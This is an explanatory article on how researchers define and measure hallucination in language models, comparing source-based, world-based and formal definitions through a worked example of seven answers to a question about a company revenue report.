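# What counts as a hallucination in a language model, and whether an accurate answer to the wrong question is one

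## What is being judged when a model answers a question

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text, and many people now use one to answer questions. People usually call an answer that reads well but is wrong a "hallucination", though researchers disagree about which kinds of error count. Under most definitions, an evaluator compares the answer with something else, such as a document or the facts, so it helps to know what the evaluator has available.

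### Prompts, sources and retrieval

A prompt is what a user types into a language model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it slightly more broadly, as any input, text or image, that a system processes to generate an output. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, repeatedly adjusting its weights (the numbers inside it) so that it reproduces the patterns in that text. The model learns grammar, a great many facts and a fair number of mistakes. When someone uses it, it builds its reply piece by piece from the prompt and its trained weights. Brunello (2026) points out in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* that nobody can precisely map what a given model has learned without asking it questions and checking the answers by hand.

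That is one reason to put something more reliable in the prompt. A prompt can hold a contract, a medical leaflet or a company report as well as a question about it. The text that the model has to work from is the source. (Brunello calls it the "context"; other researchers write "evidence" or "knowledge".)

The user doesn't have to supply the source. In retrieval-augmented generation, named after the paper *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), a search component looks through a collection of documents for passages related to the question. The system adds the best matches to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which the organisers cut a document collection into short segments and gave participants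 105 queries, each a few sentences long. Each participant's system had to find relevant segments and write an answer of at most 400 words, linking every sentence to the segments that were supposed to support it.

In such a system, the search may fetch the wrong passages, or the model may depart from the right ones, but the user sees only the final answer. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) warns that poor retrieval often makes the answer both less faithful to the passages and less relevant to the question. Even with a good source, the model can still add things it picked up in training.

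### Splitting an answer into claims

A single sentence can be partly right and partly wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked early commercial models for short biographies and found that a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information on average. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some pieces but not others. Marking a whole sentence true or false would hide this, and marking a whole biography that way would hide much more.

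Evaluators split the output into claims, each a single statement that somebody could check and find true or false. They then find evidence for each claim and judge it separately. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) calls this general approach "decompose-then-verify". The score is a fraction, which *FActScore* calculates by dividing the number of supported claims by the total number of claims and averaging the result over the prompts that the model did not decline to answer.

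The denominator of that fraction, the number of claims in the answer, depends on how finely the answer is divided. Metropolitansky and Larson use the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits naturally into one claim for each state. But one could also extract "California has implemented a ban", or even "California exists", and there is no obvious place to stop. Suppose an answer contains one true claim and one false one, so that half of its claims are wrong. If we divide the true claim into four trivial truths, only a fifth of the claims are wrong, even though the answer is the same.

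Claims also lose meaning when they are taken out of context. In another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, John Smith says on a podcast about electric vehicles that he supports government regulations. If this is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker may find that Smith opposes regulation of something else and mark the claim false. The question is part of the context too. If a user asks for celebrities' views on the Middle East and the answer includes "John has called for peace", Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction tool, Claimify, may write the claim as "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", adding in brackets what the question implied.

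Language models now do much of this splitting, and they seem to do it well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 machine-extracted claims from 15 responses by hand. One claim misstated the original, 13 made no sense without context, and the model missed three others. The error rate is low, though the sample is small. People find it harder to agree on which sentences contain a checkable claim. When Metropolitansky and Larson's three annotators sorted sentences that way, their agreement rose from only 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

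### Who does the judging

Checking claims by hand is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a judge model, a language model prompted with written criteria to grade another model's output. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong judge models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. It also lists known faults, including a tendency to favour text that the judge model itself produced. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of judge models, found that a judge can give nearly the same verdicts on every run while still being heavily biased by the order of the candidate answers.

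A judge model applies the rule in its prompt, and these rules differ. *WinSyn* (2026), a tool for testing question-answering systems on business documents, prompts its judge to break an answer into claims and search the retrieved passages for support. A fully supported claim earns one point, a partly supported claim half a point, and an unsupported claim nothing. Common knowledge counts as supported even if it isn't in the passages. Another evaluator could reasonably leave out that last rule, and would get different scores for the same answers.

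### Three things to check against

An evaluator can compare an answer with the source, with the world, and with the question.

An answer that agrees with the source is faithful. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose testing this by putting "According to" and the name of the source in front of the statement, then asking whether an ordinary listener would accept the result. The source need not contain the exact words. If a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of *Wonderwall Music*, it supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, because the listener can work out his age from the two dates. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the source is right.

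An answer is factual if it agrees with the world, but in practice someone has to choose what stands in for the world. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia, and argued that a statement's truth should be judged against a body of knowledge that readers trust. This is probably the only workable approach, but it means that a "factual" score always measures agreement with a particular reference.

An answer is responsive if it addresses all or part of what the user wanted to find out. Checking for this is related to checking whether a model followed its instructions, which Brunello calls totally different from checking content.

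In practice, an answer can pass one of the three checks and fail another. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks where the band One Direction are from. The model answered London, which was in the supplied text, and added Mullingar, in Ireland. Mullingar is also correct, but nothing in the text supported it. An answer can also be wrong because it follows an inaccurate source. In one of Min and colleagues' cases, a search-based system copied an inaccurate line about a film's awards from Wikipedia.

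An answer can also be relevant to the question but only partly supported by its source. For example, a student asks what documents a university application requires, and the answer lists the two in the source plus two plausible extras. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) describes this as a typical failure in student advice. *FActScore* found the reverse problem in PerplexityAI, a search-based system. Human annotators labeled 14.8% of its claims "irrelevant" to the prompt, partly because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person it was asked about.

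Some source checks would allow such copying by design. A judge prompt in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) passes an answer as faithful if the source supports everything in it, "irrespective of whether it is relevant to the QUESTION". By contrast, the verifier in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) can mark a claim irrelevant, in which case it does not count as supported. Both designs are sensible, but they measure different things, and a reader could not tell this from the two final percentages alone.

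Answers can score higher on a source check when they have no source. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers written with retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902 for faithfulness, while answers written without passages scored 0.978. The scoring tool checked only for claims that contradicted the source, and without a source there was nothing to contradict. The paper rightly treats the higher score as an artefact and recommends reading faithfulness alongside a measure of relevance.

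### Seven answers to one question

An example small enough to keep in mind makes these differences easier to handle. An invented company publishes a report. According to the report, third-quarter revenue fell from $40 million to $34 million after a fire closed the Leeds plant for five weeks. A user gives the report to a model and asks, "Why did revenue fall in the third quarter?" Suppose that the report is accurate, that the company has no finance director called Tom Hale, and that it never attempted a merger. The model might give any of these answers:

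- (A) "A fire closed the Leeds plant for five weeks." Nothing is odd here, unless one objects that the report has "after" where the answer needs "because".
- (B) "A fire closed it for five days." This is the right event with the wrong length.
- (C) "The finance director, Tom Hale, blamed a failed merger." The report mentions neither the man nor the merger, and neither exists.
- (D) "Revenue fell by 15%." The figure is right, but it gives the size of the fall, and the user asked for the cause.
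- (E) "Events in the quarter reduced revenue." This is true, and it is about causes, but it does not name one.
- (F) "I don't know." This is an abstention, an output that declines to answer, although the answer was in the report.
- (G) "A fire closed the plant, which is in the north of England." The location is correct, but it comes from general knowledge and not from the report.

Claim-splitting can give a misleading answer the same score as one that contains nothing false. Answer G claims that a fire closed the plant and that the plant is in the north of England. Both are true, but a strict source check finds support only for the first, so G scores 50%. Answer B claims that a fire closed the plant and that the closure lasted five days. It also scores 50% on the strict check, although it would mislead the user about how long the plant was shut. Under the *WinSyn* rule about common knowledge,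 the location in G can count as supported, which raises G's score to 100%.

The 15% in answer D doesn't appear in the report, but a drop of $6 million from $40 million is 15%, and most listeners would accept the statement "According to the report, revenue fell by 15%." A judge model that only looks for matching words could mark D as unfaithful, but one that calculates the percentage will find it faithful. D is also factual, because the report is accurate.

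The problem with answer D is visible only when it is read together with the question. Written out in the manner of Claimify, with the context from the question in brackets, answer A becomes "[Revenue fell because] a fire closed the Leeds plant for five weeks", which is what the user wanted to know. Answer D becomes "[Revenue fell because] revenue fell by 15%", which explains nothing. Answer E fits the bracket grammatically, but "[Revenue fell because] events in the quarter reduced revenue" tells the user almost nothing new.

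The first question to settle is what the word "hallucination" covers, given that B, C and G each depart from the report in a different way. The second is how to classify D and E, when every claim in them is true but the user still does not know why revenue fell.

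## Hallucination as disagreement with a source or with the facts

Answers B, C and G all depart from the company report, but none of them would count as a hallucination under the earliest definitions for generated text. Those definitions come from machine translation and describe output much stranger than a wrong number.

### Translations unrelated to the original

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where it had a mostly positive sense. Researchers there used it for programs that sharpen a blurry picture or fill a gap in one with plausible detail. Translation researchers then used it to describe a fault.

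Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared neural translation systems, which were new at the time, with the statistical systems that came before them. They trained each system on one kind of text and tested it on others. One test sentence was a German film subtitle, "Schaue um dich herum", which means "Look around you". A neural system trained on software texts translated it as "Switches to paused", and one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls". A statistical system trained on medical texts gave "Schaue by dich around", which is useless too, but at least the reader can see that something has gone wrong. Koehn and Knowles worried that fluent nonsense would mislead people who only wanted the gist of a foreign text, and they called it "hallucinated content". (Ji and colleagues say that this early work did not use the term, but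 it did.)

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) defined hallucinations as translations "completely untethered from the source material" and described a method for provoking them. Researchers using such methods make a small change to the input, such as a misspelling, and look for a drastic change in the translation. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) also covered hallucinations that occur when the input is unchanged. Some are "detached", meaning fluent but about something else. In an example that Ji and colleagues reproduce, a German sentence about more rigorous controls came out as "Blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by a remark about the privilege of fighting. Others are "oscillatory", meaning they repeat a phrase over and over.

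This standard is strict. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) puts hallucinations at the extreme end of translation errors and warns that the word means something else in work on summaries and question answering. Neither answer B nor answer C is detached in Raunak and colleagues' sense. Answer B gets the length of the closure wrong but is plainly about the fire in the report, and even answer C, which invents a finance director, is about the right company and quarter.

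It is hard to say exactly where an ordinary translation error becomes a hallucination. Ji and colleagues note that definitions in translation tend to be qualitative and subjective, so researchers often find hallucinations by reading, and they call for a measurable cut-off. They also describe translation work that counts much smaller departures from the source as hallucinations. In one example from that work, the original says that Mike goes to the bookstore on Thursday, and the translation has him go there "happily" and "with his friend". The translation is clearly based on its source, but it adds two details. Researchers who study summaries worry about this kind of addition too.

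### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied programs that reduce a BBC news article to one sentence. Under their definition, a summary is hallucinated if it contains any text, however short, that the article does not support. They allow paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the article.

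They then divide hallucinations by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the article. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and that his main rival was likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan. One program called Khan a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that isn't in the article, as when another program called Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith".

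In their survey, Ji and colleagues kept the two labels but defined them differently. An output is an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. If the source says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the source discusses COVID-19 vaccine trials without mentioning China, the statement that China has started trials is an extrinsic hallucination, even though it could well be true.

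For most examples the two versions agree. Answer B gives the wrong length for the closure described in the report, so it is intrinsic under both. Answers C and G bring in things that the report never mentions (Tom Hale, the merger, the north of England), so both are extrinsic. But suppose a model answered, "The Leeds plant earned only $34 million." The plant and the figure are both in the report, but $34 million is the revenue of the whole company. Maynez and colleagues would call this answer intrinsic because it wrongly combines information from the report. By Ji and colleagues' wording it is extrinsic, because the report doesn't state what the plant earned and so doesn't contradict the answer. The two versions also disagree on the Sadiq Khan example if the article doesn't mention whether he had ever been mayor. Both groups would still count these answers as hallucinations, so the choice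 of version affects comparisons of intrinsic rates between papers but not the total number of hallucinations.

Maynez and colleagues measured how common these errors were. They took 500 articles and five one-sentence summaries of each, four from programs of the time and one from the BBC's own journalists. Three trained annotators marked every unsupported stretch of text, and a summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one of the same words. The four programs hallucinated in 73.1% to 79.3% of their summaries, and the journalists in 76.9%, a higher rate than two of the programs.

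The journalists were doing their jobs properly. They wrote their sentences as introductions to the articles, and often included true information that the articles did not repeat. Only 7.4% of their summaries had an intrinsic hallucination, compared with 16.9% to 19.9% of the programs' summaries. Nearly all the journalists' other "hallucinations" were additions. A definition that gives professional journalists a hallucination rate of 77% measures something other than error, although that may still be useful to measure.

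### From the source to the world

Maynez and colleagues called a true addition a "factual hallucination". For example, one program's summary of the Goldsmith article mentioned the "2016" election. The article did not give the year, but 2016 was correct, and the journalist's summary also included it.

They ran a second test to find out how often additions were true. Annotators looked for evidence for the programs' hallucinated summaries in the article, on Wikipedia and through Google. The test left out the journalists' sentences, which were presumed to be factual. Over 90% of the programs' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, which is a good reason to suspect unsupported text, at least from programs of that generation.

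The change of standard helped some programs more than others. The best program had learned from a large body of general text before it learned to summarise, so it had some background knowledge to add. Its failure rate fell from 73.1%, when annotators checked only against the article, to 65.3% when they also accepted summaries that were factually correct. The runner-up, which could copy words directly from the article, went from 75.3% to 72.7%. The gap between the two programs therefore grew from 2.2 percentage points to 7.4, although their summaries had not changed. Maynez and colleagues considered hallucinations in a summary acceptable if they are factual and make it better, though they noted that researchers had reached no consensus.

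Research on question answering moved further from judging output against a supplied source, because people often ask a model questions without giving it a document. In 2022, Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination for this task, but observed that most work treated world knowledge as the source. In one of their examples, the input is only a request about the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the answer describes it as an index of 30 major stock *indexes*, when it tracks 30 companies. They class this as an intrinsic hallucination, meaning one that contradicts the source, although the user supplied no source.

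This widening made the vocabulary harder to follow. Ji and colleagues use "faithful" for the source and "factual" for the world, but they also cite work that uses "factual" for agreement with the input document, which makes the two words mean the same thing. "Faithful" has also come to cover agreement with the facts. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) defines faithfulness as alignment with "the ground truth or source material". The definition includes both because an evaluator can check a summary against its source alone, but needs a known correct answer to check a reply to an open question. Still, a reader of a faithfulness score under that definition has to find out which of the two the evaluator used.

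The older meaning also survives in some odd cases. Researchers have shown that language models can reproduce private details from their training text, such as a real person's telephone number. Such a number does harm because it is correct, but Ji and colleagues still count it as a form of hallucination because it was not in the source that the user supplied.

### When the two yardsticks disagree

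Answer G adds a true detail about the plant's location that isn't in the report. This makes G a hallucination under a strict source-based definition, such as Maynez and colleagues', but not under a world-based one. Few readers would be upset by either classification, because the detail doesn't conflict with anything in the report.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a sharper example, in which a passage says that water has a smell. A model asked to work from the passage writes that water is odourless, which is factually correct but contradicts the source. If the model had repeated that water has a smell, it would have been faithful to the source but wrong. No answer about whether water smells can be both faithful and correct, so an evaluator has to choose which standard to apply.

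The right choice depends on why the user wants the text. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement needs to know what the witness claimed, including any mistakes, so a model that silently corrects the statement does harm. A child with a chemistry question is better off being told that water is odourless. A user asking about the company report would probably want its figures, with a warning if any were wrong.

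*FaithBench*, a collection of model-written summaries with human labels, uses the source as its standard but sorts departures from it into three groups. Annotators could call a departure "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree about it, "benign" if it was clearly unsupported by the passage but true or sensible enough for a reader to accept, and "unwanted" otherwise. Within the unwanted group, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the passage, while an extrinsic one is both unsupported by the passage and not factual, which gives "extrinsic" a third meaning. Answer G would be extrinsic for Ji and colleagues but benign in *FaithBench*. The odourless water is harder to classify because it contradicts the passage, as an intrinsic hallucination does, but agrees with common knowledge, so an annotator who welcomed the correction could call it benign.

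These labels had a large effect on the rates. Bao and colleagues collected 660 summaries, ten models' versions of each of 66 passages, and classified each summary by the worst label in it:

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |

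GPT-4o ranks first of the ten if only unwanted departures count, and GPT-3.5-Turbo ranks first if everything counts. Counting everything also moves Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fourth place to joint seventh, because about a fifth of its summaries contained nothing worse than a benign addition. A buyer who wanted a strict summariser would therefore choose a different model from one who didn't mind some helpful background. These models are long out of date, and the percentages are much higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Bao and colleagues deliberately picked passages on which automatic detectors disagreed.

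People also find the middle categories hard to apply. The annotators' agreement was 0.748, where 1 is perfect, when they only had to separate clean summaries from unwanted hallucinations. It fell to 0.58 when they also had to distinguish questionable cases. Most were specialists in detecting hallucinations, and they had discussed their disagreements before these figures were calculated.

### Van Deemter's critique

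Kees van Deemter's *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024) argues that researchers are still unclear about important aspects of evaluating generated text, and cites the competing classifications of hallucination as evidence. The article mainly covers data-to-text generation, in which a program turns structured records, such as the statistics of a basketball game, into prose. It considers hallucination alongside omission, where the text leaves out something in the data, and proposes a logic-based synthesis of the existing classifications.

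Logic offers three tests for comparing an answer with the company report. They check whether everything in the answer follows from the report, whether everything in the report follows from the answer, and whether both could be true together. Answer G fails the first test because the plant's location does not follow from the report, and the second because nobody could recover the revenue figures from the answer. It passes the third. Answer B fails all three, since the plant cannot have closed for both five days and five weeks. These tests are attractive because they distinguish adding, leaving out and contradicting without requiring an evaluator to know where the model found its material, which an evaluator usually cannot see.

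Omission is harder to carry over from data-to-text generation to question answering. Answer A leaves out both revenue figures, but nobody who asked why revenue fell would object. We can use logic to list what an answer leaves out, but we still have to decide what it should have included. Van Deemter also sees remaining limitations in all current thinking about hallucination.

### A general definition

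Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, take a different approach. They leave the yardstick blank and ask each evaluator to fill it in. Their definition, which they kept when they revised the paper in June 2026, takes an input *x* and an output *y* and has four parts:

- The reference world model, *W*, is whatever counts as the truth for the task. Formally it is a triple (*S*, *H*, *R*). *S* is a set of possible states of the world, *H* is a set of possible histories of the interaction, such as instructions and earlier messages, and *R* is a set of rules about which states and histories can occur together.
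- The view function, *V*, selects the part of *W* that is relevant to the input. Liu and colleagues also describe it as the part that the model is supposed to have access to.
- The conflict policy, *P*, settles which information wins when two pieces of it disagree. One possible policy is that retrieved documents override whatever the model learned in training.
- The truth function, *T*, takes the input and a single claim *c* and returns one of three values, "true", "false" or "unknown", given *W* and *P*.

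Let *C*(*y*) be the set of claims that a user can observe in the output *y*. Then *y* contains a hallucination with respect to *W* and *P* if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* in *C*(*y*).

An output therefore never simply hallucinates under this definition. It does so relative to a stated world and policy. For a summary, *W* might be the document. For an open question it might be the public record, as in Liu and colleagues' example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model had no documents to look at, so the view is empty, but the official records still make the claim false. (The formalism is a little loose here. The conflict policy is supposed to reconcile information within the view, and an empty view has nothing in it to reconcile.)

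An example from Liu and colleagues shows how much the conflict policy matters. Suppose a user asks where Sherlock Holmes lived, and a model replies, "Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street." Suppose also that *W* contains both Arthur Conan Doyle's stories and the historical records of Victorian London, and that the view includes both. In the stories, Holmes had rooms at that address, but according to the records, there was no such man.

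If the stories override the records on questions about their characters, the truth function returns "true", and the answer is not a hallucination because it contains no false claim. If the records override the stories, the truth function returns "false", because a man who never existed cannot have lived anywhere, and the same answer is a hallucination. The first policy suits a question about literature, and the second would suit a request for a list of real Victorian detectives. Both are reasonable, but if a benchmark doesn't specify its policy, each grader has to pick one.

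### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose the model adds that Holmes was born on a Tuesday. The stories don't give the day, so under the first policy the truth function returns "unknown". The added claim cannot make the output a hallucination, because Liu and colleagues' rule requires a false claim. The rule is based on the idea that a hallucination reveals an inaccurate picture of the world, and a claim cannot be shown to disagree with the reference world on a point that world leaves open.

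Ji and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an evaluator takes the source alone as the reference world, Liu and colleagues would class the same claim as unknown, not as a hallucination.

Liu and colleagues present the earlier definitions as special cases of their own, which an evaluator can recover by changing *W* and *P*. For extrinsic hallucinations this works only with an extra rule, that anything the source leaves out is false. Their own example of a summary comes close to such a rule, since it treats the article as a "complete and authoritative" description of events. The table applies their definition to the three answers that depart from the company report, first without the extra rule, then with it, and finally with a wider reference world:

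| Answer | Report only; omitted means unknown | Report only; omitted means false | Report and the wider world |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (five days) | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| C (Tom Hale and the merger) | Not a hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| G (north of England) | Not a hallucination | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |

The middle column matches Maynez and colleagues' definition. Answers D and E contain no false claims, so they are not hallucinations in any column. Answers A and F are not hallucinations in any column either. The hallucination rate for the seven answers is one in seven, three in seven or two in seven, depending on the column.

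Answer C does not count as a hallucination in the first column, even though the model invented a man, a job and a merger, because the report never rules them out. An evaluator could therefore lower a model's hallucination rate by choosing a smaller reference world, so that more claims count as unknown. Liu and colleagues require evaluators to declare *W*, which at least makes this choice visible. They also accept that unknown claims may need separate rules.

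One of their own examples suggests how tricky those rules could be. A user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the system retrieves a document saying that Freedonia is a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the population is two million. Liu and colleagues mark the two claims about the capital false and the population claim unknown, because nobody knows the fictional country's population. But if the capital is false because the country isn't real, a population of two million looks false for the same reason. They seem to have judged the capital against the real world and the population against the film. The output counts as a hallucination either way, since it contains at least one false claim, but scoring each claim separately would require deciding whether the population claim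 is false or unknown.

### One false claim is enough

Liu and colleagues' rule depends only on whether a false claim exists, so splitting a true claim into smaller ones doesn't affect the result, though it can change a percentage score.

The rule penalizes long answers, though, so a model could improve its score considerably by writing less. If each claim had an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims would have about an 18% chance of counting as a hallucination, and one with fifty claims about 64%.

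Liu and colleagues' rule also treats trivial and dangerous errors alike. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to yes-or-no definitions for this reason. If a system that summarises medical consultations wrongly records that the patient was vomiting, this could lead to the wrong treatment. If it wrongly records that the patient's wife was vomiting, the patient's care will probably not suffer. Both summaries contain a false claim, so the rule classifies them the same way. An evaluator could measure severity in addition to applying the definition, and should do so for medical use.

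### What the definition leaves open

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition still leaves evaluators some choices. One is which claims to extract from an answer. From answer C, an evaluator might extract only the literal claim that a finance director called Tom Hale blamed a failed merger, none of which the report mentions. Another evaluator might read the answer together with the question and extract "revenue fell because a merger failed". A judge model could easily decide that this contradicts the report, which mentions only a fire, and C would then count as a hallucination even in the first column of the table.

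The choice is harder still when the output is an action. In another of their examples, a user tells a web-browsing model to press the "Submit" button on a payment form, and the page has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The model tries to click "Submit" anyway. Liu and colleagues extract the claim that a "Submit" button exists, which is false. (They put a model that sees the page correctly but ignores its instructions in a separate category of error.)

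The other main limit for Liu and colleagues is that no complete record of the truth exists for open questions, so an evaluator has to use a bounded, dated reference world, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. Policies for handling conflicts between sources can also be subjective. Liu and colleagues do not claim that every task has one correct policy, and ask only that evaluators state the one they used.

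They also propose to build tests in small worlds where the truth is fully known. In chess, a program that has the exact position and the rules can check whether White can take Black's queen in one move. The tester can vary how much of the game the model sees without changing the truth. This removes most of the doubt about *W*, but the test questions are much tidier than the ones people ask. No set of rules determines why a company's revenue fell, so an evaluator still has to decide whether the company's own report is good enough to judge the answer against.

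## Factual error, fabrication, or both

Answers B and C are both wrong about the company. B gets the length of a real closure wrong, which is a factual error, meaning a false claim about something real. C describes a finance director and a merger that don't exist, which is a fabrication, meaning an invented person, event, document or detail that nothing supports.

Some people call any false claim a hallucination, so B and C both count. Others use the word only for inventions, so only C counts. A third group counts both but records them as separate subtypes. For the seven answers about the company, the first and third groups would report a hallucination rate of two in seven, and the second group would report one in seven.

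### Any false claim

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, uses "hallucination" to mean "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", whether or not they involve fabrication. In its example, a leading open-source model was asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a real person, and told to answer only if it knew. The model gave a wrong date on each of three attempts.

Formal work uses an even broader definition. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, sets out one from an earlier paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Let *f* be a function that gives the one correct output for every possible input. A model *h* hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage *i* of its training, there is at least one input *s* for which *h*[*i*](*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*). *Hallucination is Inevitable* proves that every computable model hallucinates with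 respect to some *f*. It does this by choosing an *f* that disagrees with the first stage of the model on the first input, with the second stage on the second input, and so on, so that every stage is wrong on at least one input.

Cossio concludes that hallucination is an innate limitation of language models, but this depends heavily on the definition. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would never invent a person or misreport a fire, but it would still hallucinate in this formal sense, because "I don't know" is not the output that *f* gives. The theorem shows that no model can be right about everything, which doesn't mean that every model must make things up.

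### Where a misreport becomes an invention

Counting only inventions as hallucinations requires separating them from ordinary errors, which is hard to do consistently. Nothing in the report supports the five days in answer B, so one could say that B invents a five-day closure. We call it a misreport because the rest of the answer clearly refers to the real fire. If more of the details were wrong, that classification would be doubtful. "A flood closed the Bristol plant for five days" could be a garbled account of the Leeds fire or an invented flood, and we can't tell which from the sentence alone. Maynez and colleagues' example of "Nigel Goldsmith" is just as unclear, since the program may have given a real politician the wrong first name or invented a politician.

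### Contradiction and fabrication as subtypes

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses "factuality hallucination" for output that conflicts with real-world facts or that nobody can verify, and divides these hallucinations into two types. An evaluator who counts both types can put a borderline case in the wrong one without changing the total.

A factual contradiction is a checkable claim that conflicts with real-world information. The claim may name the wrong entity, as when a model says that Thomas Edison, rather than Alexander Graham Bell, invented the telephone. It may also state the wrong relation between real entities. For example, the claim that Edison invented the light bulb is a relation error because he improved existing designs.

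A factual fabrication is a claim that nobody can verify against established knowledge. In Huang and colleagues' example, a user asks how building the Eiffel Tower affected the environment. The model replies that it drove the Parisian tiger to extinction, although there is no evidence that such an animal existed. The model adds that the tower is widely recognised as the start of the global green architecture movement. Huang and colleagues call this second claim an "overclaim" and count it as a fabrication too, even though the tower and the movement are both real.

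Answer B is a factual contradiction, because the length of the closure is on record. Its subtype is unclear, since a wrong number is neither a wrong entity nor quite a wrong relation. Answer C is harder to classify. The merger looks like a fabrication. But if the company's website names somebody else as finance director, the claim that Tom Hale holds the job conflicts with a known fact, just as the claim that Edison invented the telephone does. An invented answer to a question with a known answer is usually a factual contradiction as well.

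The overlap arises because Huang and colleagues define fabrication by the state of the evidence, whereas most people use the word for something made up. A claim that nobody can verify may even be true. If a model adds that the night manager was the first to smell smoke, perhaps he was. Later work has not settled on one version:

- *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) adopts the same division but defines fabrication as inventing information that does not exist in reality and presenting it as true. It then includes unverifiable claims as well.
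- *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the test of whether known evidence can verify the claim.
- *HAD* (2025), which describes language models built to detect hallucinations, asks whether established knowledge directly refutes the claim. Among the claims it does not refute, "fabricated entity" is a separate type for new names, concepts or objects with no basis in the real world.

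The last version is probably the easiest to apply, because an evaluator can search for Tom Hale more easily than trace the origin of a false number. *HAD* also exempts creative fiction, as any definition based on invention must.

Some evidence suggests that the two failures are worth recording separately. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, describes a test that starts with a database of made-up facts, such as the landlords, tenants and rents in a set of leases. A program writes documents from those facts using templates, so the tester knows the correct answer to every question, including questions about facts the documents don't contain. Roig tested more than 30 models and found that some that were very good at finding facts in the documents still fabricated others. A single error rate would not show this difference, although missing a fact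 in a lease is not quite the same failure as misreporting the length of a closure.

### Comparing the answer with the training data

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, instead call an output a hallucination if it is inconsistent with either the input or the model's training data. They treat whether the output is true as a separate question of factuality. An earlier survey, *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), also argued that it is crucial to distinguish factual errors from hallucinations.

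In Bang and colleagues' main example, written at the end of 2024, a user asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 gives the Tokyo games of 2021. The answer is out of date, because Paris hosted the games in 2024, but it agrees with the training data, so they class it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. If the model had said the latest games were in Cape Town, which has never hosted them, that would be a hallucination. A warm description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, is also a hallucination.

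A true statement can also be a hallucination, as with the odourless water in *FaithBench*. Bang and colleagues call the answer "Paris" a hallucination if a document says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and the user asks where they were held according to the document.

They call a hallucination "intrinsic" if it conflicts with the input. An "extrinsic" hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. This is a fourth meaning of "extrinsic". With the company report in the prompt, answer B is therefore intrinsic. Answer C is extrinsic as long as no training text mentions Tom Hale or the merger.

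Suppose the user asks the same question without supplying the report, and the model learned about the fire from a news story that wrongly gave the closure as five days. Answer B is then a factual error but not a hallucination. If every story in the training data had correctly given five weeks, the same answer would be a hallucination.

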